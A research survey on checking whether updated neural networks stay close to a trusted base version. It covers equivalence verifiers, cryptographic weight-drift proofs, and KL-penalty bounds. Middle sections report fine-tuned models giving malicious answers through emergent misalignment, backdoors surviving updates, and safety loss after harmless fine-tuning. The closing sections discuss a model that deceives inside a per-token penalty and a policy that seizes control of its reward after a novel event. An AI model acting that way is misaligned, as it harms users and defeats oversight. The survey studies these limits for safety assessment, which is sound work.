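A program can quickly check a claimed disagreement on an input by running both versions on it, but finding such an input is much harder. Teuber and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, finding a violation of Top-1 equivalence is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Proving that no violation exists is therefore coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved the same for ε-equivalence. Proving δ-Top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, but the same argument can't show that it is no harder because softmax uses exponentials.

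Verifying an ordinary property of a single network is also coNP-complete, so comparing versions is no easier in the worst case. For example, if the base version outputs zero for every input, proving that another network is ε-equivalent to it means proving that the other network's outputs stay between −ε and ε, which is an ordinary property of one network. Any reduction in work must come from the similarity between the versions.

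In experiments on networks that classify rice grains, Teuber and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the two versions' weights. Tracking the difference between the versions worked best when this total was below 100, and below 20 it made the median proof more than 100 times faster. The benefit fell as pruning and retraining moved the weights further apart. It was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, possibly because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

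### What VeryDiff proved

The researchers tested VeryDiff on four groups of networks, comparing each network with pruned versions of itself. The aircraft networks advise pilots on avoiding collisions and have hidden layers of 50 neurons. The networks that recognise handwritten digits range from two hidden layers of 100 neurons to three of 1,024. The particle and rice classifiers have two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons.

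Each question consists of a pair of networks, an input set and a kind of equivalence. The next table shows how many times VeryDiff proved equivalence with and without tracking the difference. The remaining questions ended in a disagreement, a false alarm or a timeout.

| Equivalence and networks | Questions | Proofs with tracking | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε, aircraft | 306 | 150 | 149 |
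| ε, digits, pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| ε, digits, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1, digits, pruned | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1, digits, pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| δ-Top-1, particles, pruned and retrained | 1,600 | 77 | 73 |
| δ-Top-1, rice, pruned | 640 | 236 | 200 |
| δ-Top-1, rice, pruned and retrained | 1,152 | 347 | 339 |

The results support the argument about Top-1 equivalence, since tracking slightly reduced the number of Top-1 proofs. For ε-equivalence on the digit networks, tracking made a large difference. But the digit proofs cover only small regions around 100 reference images. In each region, either every pixel can vary slightly or 15 to 24 chosen pixels can take any value. A proof that two versions agree on all such variations of one handwritten 7 does not extend to a 7 in someone else's handwriting.

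δ-Top-1 equivalence allowed much larger input sets. For the particle classifiers, the largest let every input range over three standard deviations on either side of its average. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On the questions that both tools solved, VeryDiff was a median of 324.5 times faster, though the researchers ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread. Most of the advantage in the number of proofs did not come from tracking the difference, because VeryDiff found 73 without it. Tracking mainly saved time, with speedups of up to 677 times at δ = 0.99. In one case at δ = 0.9, it produced a proof in 300 seconds, while the version without tracking had covered only 19% of the input set when it reached the ten-minute limit.

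The 1,600 questions about particle classifiers came from combining 40 pruned networks, five sizes of input set and eight confidence thresholds. VeryDiff found an actual disagreement in 1,427 of them. Some of the pruned networks were poor replacements. One with four hidden layers fell from 74.6% accuracy to about 35% after losing 30% of its neurons. Even so, the high rate of disagreement suggests that proofs over a wide range of inputs will often be impossible after pruning, because the statement to be proved is false.

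Some of the successful proofs guarantee very little. α,β-CROWN proved equivalence for only ten of the 40 pruned networks. For seven of these, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a lower threshold, which is a stronger result. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷. Such a certificate covers only inputs to which the base version assigns a label with at least 99.99999% confidence. If the input set contains none, the certificate holds regardless of what the pruned network outputs. A certificate of δ-Top-1 equivalence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many realistic inputs reach the threshold.

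### Trust in the base version

VeryDiff proves that two versions agree, but it assumes the base version is reliable. Teuber and colleagues write, "we consider the reference NN f₁ (incl. its confidence) trustworthy". The original particle classifiers were right about 75% of the time, so a perfect copy would be wrong on about a quarter of the test examples. A high confidence threshold may exclude many of these errors, but only if the base version tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the base version confidently gives the wrong label when a backdoor trigger is present, the proof guarantees that the new version will give the same wrong label.

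The definition also puts no limit on the new version for inputs where the base version's confidence is below δ. If the base version gives its top label a confidence of 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the new version can assign complete confidence to a different label. A developer cannot simply repeat the argument for a third version, because the proof does not establish the second version's confidence.

The proof also applies to the mathematical network, whereas a computer running the network rounds the result of each calculation. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the available equivalence tools lack a principled argument that their proofs hold despite rounding, and they left quantized networks out of their tests for this reason. The tools can also have bugs. In 13 cases, the verifier Marabou reported a false disagreement while all the other tools certified equivalence.

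### Reusing an old proof

Incremental verification saves work without relying on the verdict for the base version. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from a proof about the base version and produces a full proof of the same property for the new one.

IVAN works with verifiers that use branch and bound. Such a verifier first bounds the network's output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, for example by separating the inputs that make a certain neuron positive from those that make it negative. It then bounds each part, and keeps splitting until it can settle every part. The splits form a tree, and finding good splits takes much of the effort.

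IVAN saves the tree from the base version, removes splits that achieved little and starts verifying the new version from the rest. In the researchers' small example, verifying the updated network from scratch took nine bounding calculations. Starting from the ends of the old tree's branches reduced this to five, and also removing an unhelpful split reduced it to three. On larger tests, IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for aircraft networks.

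IVAN computes all the bounds in its final proof from the new version's weights. It uses the old proof only to guide where it splits, so a mistake in the old proof could waste time but could not make a false property appear true. IVAN is therefore not a diff-only check. Its speedups are modest compared with VeryDiff's, but IVAN establishes that the new version has the required property, while VeryDiff establishes that it behaves like the base version.

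If the base version violated the property, the incremental method in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) first looks for a violation by the new version in the same part of the tree. This can quickly expose a fault that both versions share, whereas a proof of equivalence would show only that the new version behaves like the base version, including any faults. The time saved depends on the size of the modification.

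A verifier can also reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that it has proved impossible for any input that violates the property. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) collects conflicts while verifying a network and uses them to speed up verification of a pruned or quantized version. Compression can make an impossible combination possible, so the method checks each conflict against the new network before using it.

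Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, skip that check, but they reuse conflicts only between questions about one unchanged network. They prove that a conflict remains valid when a later question covers a smaller part of the original input set or a narrower range of forbidden outputs. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their proof does not cover changes to the weights, so a developer who updates the network cannot reuse the conflicts without checking them again.

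### How far the methods reach

The largest networks in the VeryDiff experiments have about 2.9 million weights, while a large language model has billions. One way to handle harder cases is to require agreement on only a share of inputs. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the outputs of two versions differ by no more than ε on at least a stated share of an input region. This can distinguish a compressed network that exceeds this limit on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%, although both would fail a test that requires agreement on every input. But *SimCert* measures the share by volume, so the exceptions could include inputs that are common in practice or that an attacker would choose.

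Researchers are also extending difference tracking to the related problem of one network receiving two slightly different inputs. In the identity for a layer, the difference in weights is then zero, but the difference between the inputs is not. Both problems are part of relational verification, which covers statements about more than one run of a network. Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff to prove that, throughout a wide input region, small changes to an input do not change a network's confident answers. Their tool handles layers of up to 500 neurons, whereas the previous best method for this property handled networks of about 15 neurons.

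*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) combines difference tracking with branch and bound. Its tool, SABRE, splits a problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative, whereas earlier methods split on the sign of the neuron's value in a single run. The researchers tested SABRE on 817 problems, all comparing two inputs to one network rather than two versions of a network. The networks had 305 to 9,518 neurons, and time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours. An existing method without splitting solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 unsolved, including 106 of the 156 about the largest network.

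## A cryptographic proof that the weights changed little

VeryDiff and similar tools need both sets of weights and work only on small networks. A company that has fine-tuned a large model may refuse to show anyone its new weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes how such a company could prove that its update stayed within a stated limit while keeping the weights secret. The proof concerns only the change in the weights and does not involve running either version on any input.

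### Proving a limit on secret weights

The scheme has three parties. A trusted provider releases the base version. A fine-tuner, whom nobody has to trust, updates it. A verifier, such as a regulator or auditor, sets a policy on how the weights may change and decides whether to accept the update.

The provider and the fine-tuner each publish a commitment, a short string computed from their model's weights. A commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but whoever published it cannot later substitute different ones. The fine-tuner then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the verifier check that the two committed models satisfy the policy without learning anything else about them.

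The policy can limit the drift in each weight matrix in one of three ways:

- **Norm.** Square the change in every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The result, the Frobenius norm, must stay below a limit.
- **Rank.** A change has rank 1 if it equals one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and rank 8 if it takes a sum of eight such products. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap and popular method of fine-tuning, produce changes of this kind. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, 65,536 numbers determine a rank-8 change, compared with 16.8 million for an arbitrary one.
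- **Sparsity.** Only a stated number of weights may change, by any amount.

To prove a rank limit, the fine-tuner encodes each matrix as a polynomial in two variables, with the weights as coefficients. A rank-8 drift then equals a sum of eight products, each multiplying a polynomial in the first variable by one in the second. The fine-tuner commits to these polynomials, and the verifier checks the equation at one random point. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that, for matrices of this size, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³. The equation must hold exactly, so an honest fine-tuner who rounds the new weights could fail the test, because rounding errors usually raise the rank.

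To prove that an update meets a sparsity limit, the fine-tuner commits to the positions and sizes of the declared changes. The verifier then picks a random number for each weight. The fine-tuner must prove that the sum of all the weight changes, each multiplied by its weight's random number, equals the same sum over the declared changes alone. An undeclared change almost certainly makes the two sums differ.

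The next table gives the costs that Shang and colleagues measured for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096.

| Limit | Size of proof | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

A proof takes longer to produce for a larger matrix, but the proof's size and the time to check it stay about the same. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using rank-8 adapters. The proof for the whole model took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of changes. These timings come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography.

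Shang and colleagues also argue that short proofs are impossible for changes without such structure. Their sketch of the argument has a gap, because one party runs the proving program without the new weights that the program needs.

### An error in the norm proof

In the norm test, the fine-tuner multiplies each weight's change by +1 or −1 at random, adds up the results and proves that the sum is below a threshold without revealing the sum. The sum's typical size (its root mean square) equals the norm of the drift, so a large drift tends to produce large sums. The fine-tuner repeats this with fresh signs, and the update passes if every sum is below the threshold.

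With a norm limit of 1 and an error rate of 0.01, the paper's formulas give 19 sums and a threshold of 4.06. The paper's theorem correctly states that an update within the limit passes at least 99% of the time, but it wrongly states that an update with a norm above 1.34 passes at most 1% of the time.

The proof misuses a standard inequality, which shows that a random sum is unlikely to be much larger than the drift's norm. Catching violations requires the opposite result, that the sum is unlikely to be small when the drift is large. The full proof in the appendix applies the inequality to the wrong event, so it does not fix the sketch in the main text.

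A change to a single weight disproves the theorem. If one weight moves by 4 and the rest stay the same, every sum is 4 or −4, so the update always passes even though the change is four times the limit. If the drift is spread over many weights, the sums roughly follow a bell curve, which gives the chances in the middle column below.

| Norm of drift (limit 1) | Chance of passing, spread over many weights | Chance of passing, one weight |
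|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 88% | 100% |
| 2 | 44% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 0% |

The test catches a spread-out drift 99% of the time only if the drift's norm is at least about 3.3. A guarantee that covers every pattern of change is possible, but it is much weaker than the published one. The Paley–Zygmund inequality limits how often a random sum can be small, and it implies that the test catches any drift with a norm above about 9.2 at least 99% of the time.

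Even that guarantee holds only for a single attempt. In the version of the scheme that needs no live exchange with the verifier, a hash of the published commitments determines the random signs. A fine-tuner can therefore make a new commitment to the same weights, get new signs and try again. An update with a 1% chance of passing would pass after about a hundred attempts on average.

The reported experiment does not fit the stated threshold either. Shang and colleagues report that the test rejected 498 of 500 spread-out drifts of 1.5 times the limit. But with their 40 sums and error rate of 0.005, the threshold would be 4.4 times the limit, and the test should have rejected only about 13%. In the GPT-2 experiment, the limit for each feedforward matrix was 3, so at the same error rate a single weight could have moved by 13 without the test rejecting the change.

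The norm test can probably be repaired by setting a threshold on the average of the squared sums, which estimates the squared norm for every pattern of change, including a change to one weight. A general-purpose proof system can also check the norm exactly, but Shang and colleagues estimate that it would need about 11 hours for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The error in the norm test does not affect the rank and sparsity proofs.

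### From a change in weights to a change in outputs

Even if a corrected proof establishes that the drift is small, an assessor still has to convert the limit on weights into a limit on outputs before carrying over a verdict about behaviour. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) proves a bound that does this for ReLU networks without biases. The bound uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so a limit on the Frobenius norm of the drift also limits its spectral norm.

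For a network with *d* layers, let *Wᵢ* be the weights of layer *i*, *Uᵢ* the change to them and *B* the length of the input vector. If no layer changes by more than 1/*d* of its own spectral norm, then

change in output ≤ *e* · *B* · (‖*W*₁‖ · … · ‖*W_d*‖) · (‖*U*₁‖/‖*W*₁‖ + … + ‖*U_d*‖/‖*W_d*‖).

The last factor is the sum of the relative changes, so it is small when the update is small. The difficulty is the product of the layers' norms, which can be enormous in a deep network. The table shows the bound for 30 layers when an update changes each layer by 0.1% and the input has length 1.

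| Spectral norm of every layer | Bound on the change in output |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| 2.0 | 8.8 × 10⁷ |

The classifier in the first section could tolerate any change in its scores smaller than 0.25. With layers of norm 2, this bound would guarantee a change that small only if each layer changed by less than about three parts in a trillion, which is far finer than the precision of ordinary stored weights.

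Most real networks probably change much less than the bound allows, but no bound based on these norms alone could be much tighter. For example, if each of the 30 layers multiplies a positive number by 2, raising every weight by 0.1% changes the output by 3.3 × 10⁷ times the input. That is only 3% of the output, so this network might also have plenty of slack, but an assessor could not learn that from the size of the drift. The lemma also doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

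Limits on the rank and sparsity of a weight change do not bound its effect on the model's outputs, because the change can still be any size. For example, adding a million to a single weight is a change of rank 1.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The worst-case bounds are too loose to settle whether small updates are harmful in practice, but experiments on language models show that some are. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, a dataset adapted from the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The fine-tuned models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent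 Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 requests for each subject. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same requests did not have this effect. The two kinds of training data differed in content, which a limit on the rank or norm of the drift does not measure.

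Outsiders do not know how many of GPT-4o's weights the fine-tuning changed, so these results alone do not show that a small change to the weights is enough. Later work on open models does show this. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a model with 14 billion weights. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began. The adapter was small in rank but not necessarily in norm, because the set-up multiplied its contribution by 256.

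In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank directly while training a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code. They then had each version generate 800 answers to the eight questions.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
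| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.1% |

A policy that accepted only rank-1 changes would have accepted the worst of these models and rejected the best. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. But each adapter figure comes from one training run, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights did not show the pattern. The pattern also depends on the data. Training on bad medical advice gave a rate of 25.1% with a rank-32 adapter and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. Low rank is therefore not always worse, but these results give no reason to treat it as a sign of safety.

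Nadaf tested a more targeted restriction on a 14-billion-weight model. He first found a small set of directions in the model's internal values that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions in the internal values throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Applying the same restriction to the weight updates left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. A limit on weight changes can therefore fail even when it targets directions known to affect the behaviour.

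Emergent misalignment varies between experiments. In Nadaf's training runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original finding. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 good examples removed the misalignment and that the model then resisted further bad training. This resistance disappeared once they matched the good answers to the bad ones in length. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated how robust the effect is. This makes the problem harder for an assessor who sees only the size or rank of the drift, because a detail as minor as the length of the training answers can change the outcome.

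### Loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning

A developer could try to rule out emergent misalignment by screening the training data for bad advice and insecure code. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken a model's safety training.

Fraser and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with low-rank adapters, the kind of update a rank policy is meant to allow. They fine-tuned two open models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on 14,624 examples from each of two general question-and-answer datasets, using versions that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested every saved version on 440 unsafe requests. In every combination, the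 fine-tuned models complied with substantially more of these requests than the base version. After four passes on one dataset, the smaller model complied with 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another, though only the seed differed.

The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers to the same questions, using the same kind of adapter and the same number of examples. This caused much less harm, and after one pass on one dataset the model was slightly safer than before. Both kinds of update would be equally acceptable under a proof about rank.

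The amount of drift is also a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed a model with 8 billion weights while it trained on 5,000 harmless examples. They measured how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them. At first the weights moved quickly in that direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score fell below 1. A developer who had set a drift limit from the early results would have greatly underestimated the effect of a little more drift.

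Public fine-tuned models vary widely in safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight relatives of a small Llama model with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The eight scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, or 3.1 points lower excluding the original pretrained model, which had never had that training. One fine-tuned model scored 14.2 points lower, and another scored 6.2 points higher. Relatives of a small Qwen model showed no average safety loss. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but a developer has to test the new version to find out whether it did.

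### Uses of a weight proof

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with a drift policy "does not guarantee correctness or benign behavior of the resulting model", and they recommend testing behaviour separately. A compliant update can also keep a backdoor from the base version.

A weight proof is more useful as evidence of provenance. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders often cannot tell which version a safety document describes, and a weight proof would help because it ties a new version to one exact base version. An ordinary 32-byte hash of the model file can show whether two files are identical, but not how they differ. However, a proof about committed weights does not establish that a company's service runs them. The verifier needs separate evidence for that, such as a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from the committed model.

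Rank and sparsity proofs can also rule out undeclared changes. In the researchers' tests, a fine-tuner claimed a rank-8 update but secretly added eight small components, and the verifier rejected all 500 attempts. It also rejected all 500 updates that changed 500 weights under a policy allowing 100. If a hospital hired a contractor to make a narrow repair to a model, these proofs would prevent the contractor from retraining the whole model unnoticed, but not from making a harmful change within the declared limit.

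The cryptography is worth using only if the weights have to stay secret. A verifier with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and calculate the norm and rank of the difference and the number of weights that changed. Either way, the result supports a conclusion about behaviour only if someone has shown that every model within the limit has the required property. Methods that certify a region of weights in advance try to show this.

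## Training held close to a trusted policy

Limiting how much the weights change guarantees little about the outputs, but developers can also limit how far the outputs move during training. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which is used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to everything it might write next.

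### What the penalty measures

The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. It makes mistakes, and enough training against it will turn up bad answers that score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that depends on how far the new version has moved from a reference policy, usually the base version. For one prompt, the distance is the KL divergence:

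KL(new ‖ base) = sum over all answers of new(answer) × ln(new(answer) / base(answer)).

The divergence is the average, over the answers the new version writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. It is measured in nats. If the new version always gives an answer that the base version gave one time in ten, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the average divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the program computes both averages from the model's own answers to the training prompts.

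*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons why the penalty looks protective. It keeps the policy's output near the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and it penalizes every answer that the base version was unlikely to give. If the base version gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, any new version at a finite divergence from it must do the same.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances reward and penalty. This policy multiplies each answer's base probability by *e* raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than *e*^(1/β) times as likely as before. That factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. For β = 0.001 it is *e*^1000, which is too large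 to be a meaningful limit. These factors are a rough guide, because real training only approximates this optimum and many algorithms rescale the rewards.

### Whether developers still use it

The claim that all the leading language models are trained with a KL penalty is out of date. It appears in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) and again in the conference version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, drops the penalty "as a common practice" and finds that this neither destabilised training nor led to over-optimisation. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had no KL penalty either. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in the training formula but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

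DeepSeek used KL divergence for a different purpose in its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialist models and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities. The divergence measures the model's distance from these newly trained specialists, so keeping it small does not keep the model close to a previously assessed version.

Developers who keep the penalty often do so for stability. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adds it, with a coefficient of 0.001, when training on human preferences collapses early. *Euston* (2026) uses the same coefficient to train a model to judge mathematical statements as true or false. The paper calls this value low and therefore treats a separate test of the model's general abilities as essential. All these recipes come from developers who publish them, so they don't show what the makers of the strongest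 closed models do.

A divergence penalty in the training recipe is also weak evidence that the new version stayed close to the base version. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, generally does not follow the gradient of the divergence it is supposed to limit, because its formula omits a correction for answers written by a slightly older policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 includes the correction. The penalty can also measure distance from a policy other than the base version. In the small experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the reference was the policy that had written the latest batch of answers, which changes during training. An assessor who wants to rely on closeness has to measure the divergence from the base version after training.

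### What one nat allows

Suppose an assessor has measured the divergence and wants to know what it implies for one kind of behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Sort all possible answers to a prompt into two groups, "event" and "no event". Let the event have probability *q* in the base version and *p* in the new one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that the divergence splits exactly into a part for the two groups and a part for the changes inside each group. The second part is never negative, so

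*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ KL(new ‖ base).

The two sides are equal if the update changes only how often the event happens, without changing the proportions within each group. Some new version can therefore reach the largest *p* that satisfies the inequality.

Take an event with a base probability of one in a million and a divergence limit of 1 nat. At *p* = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000, or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they add up to about 1. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows the event to become 95,000 times as frequent and happen in 9.5% of answers. This is possible because the limit applies to an average, and all of the divergence can come from this one group of answers. A safer base version barely helps, because the divergence depends only on the logarithm of the event's base probability. If that probability were one in a billion,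 1 nat would still allow the event in 5.9% of answers.

A limit on each answer's probability ratio works very differently. If no answer may become more than *e* times as likely, no group of answers can either, because a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. The table compares the two kinds of limit for an event with a base probability of one in a million.

| *d* | Highest probability if the divergence is at most *d* nats | Highest probability if no answer becomes more than *e*^*d* times as likely |
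|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.11 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The ratio limit has to apply to whole answers. If each token (a word or word fragment) may become 1% likelier, an answer of 1,000 tokens may become about 21,000 times likelier. GRPO's clipping of probability ratios does not bound the distance from the base version, because it applies to each token separately and compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, keeps within a ratio limit. For example, it can pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of the base version's answers, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely.

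Some other measures of distance give weaker guarantees than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. A limit of 0.1 on it would let an event that never happens under the trusted policy happen 10% of the time under the new one, whereas a finite KL divergence would keep that event impossible.

### Whether training uses the room

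Whether training produces a bad outcome that the limit permits depends on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not very rare. Suppose the base version's answers score above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new version can raise the average reward by about 10 by scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the base version. It can get the same gain by scoring above a million once in 100,000 answers, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. As the scores become more extreme, the divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, the new version gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than the base version.

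Their measurements were more reassuring than the theorem. The scores of the two open reward models they sampled were mostly consistent with light tails, for which a small divergence allows only a small gain. They also searched for the token sequence that one of the models scored highest. The base version was so unlikely to produce this sequence that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL limit therefore makes one particular bizarre text hard to produce, but it restricts a general kind of behaviour much less, because a model can carry out that behaviour in many different wordings that are together far likelier than any one of them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. It doesn't rule out the increase from one in a million to 9.5%, which needs no extreme scores.

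### Averages over prompts and tokens

Developers usually report the divergence as an average over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. If 99 prompts in 100 have a divergence of zero and the remaining one has a divergence of 1 nat, the average is only 0.01 nats, but on that one prompt the one-in-a-million event can happen 9.5% of the time. At that rate, an assessor who knew the prompt would probably see the event within about 30 answers. But the prompt is hard to find, and one that never came up in training adds nothing to the average, however differently the new version responds to it.

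Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens hides another kind of change, a change in what the model decides to do. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the penalty for a change in wording grows with the text's length, while the penalty for a change of decision stays about the same. For example, a model that decides in its first few tokens to deceive the user is penalized for that decision once. If the base version would also have continued deceptively from the same opening, the next 1,000 tokens add nothing to the penalty.

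### A predictor of trusted people is not a trusted person

So far the base version has been the trusted party. Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when it only imitates the trusted party, as a language model pretrained on human text imitates people. Pretraining makes the KL divergence of the people from the base version small, and the penalty makes the KL divergence of the new version from the base version small. Even so, the KL divergence of the new version from the people can be infinite, because KL divergences do not add up the way distances do.

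Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and a model assigns that action a probability of one in a million. The person's divergence from the model is then about a millionth of a nat, so the model is an excellent predictor of the person. If a new version takes the action 9.5% of the time, its divergence from the original model is 1 nat, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

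A careful predictor has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero, because its data doesn't show the person in every situation. To make this precise, Cohen and colleagues analyse Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

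1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well. Build a second one that behaves identically until some new event occurs and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. (Real instructions would be longer.)
3. Until the event occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
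4. When it occurs, the predictor must give a probability of at least about one in a million to pure pursuit of reward from then on.
5. A policy that pursues reward with certainty after the event therefore has a total divergence of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

The theorem generalises this. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward at a divergence that depends mainly on how complex the event, the reward and the target are to describe. This holds however carefully the people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also imitate the base version until the event and save its whole allowance of divergence for afterwards.

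The theorem describes a worst case. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the proof shows that the policy exists but not that training would find it. The theorem is also alarming only if getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward away from people.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, the researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base version. In a written conversation, the policy in training played a teacher and a second copy of Mixtral played a student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. With an ordinary penalty, the policy either never learned a high-reward strategy or learned one and was no longer restrained by the penalty. The researchers instead built a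 network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence for each 256-token conversation, with a limit of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

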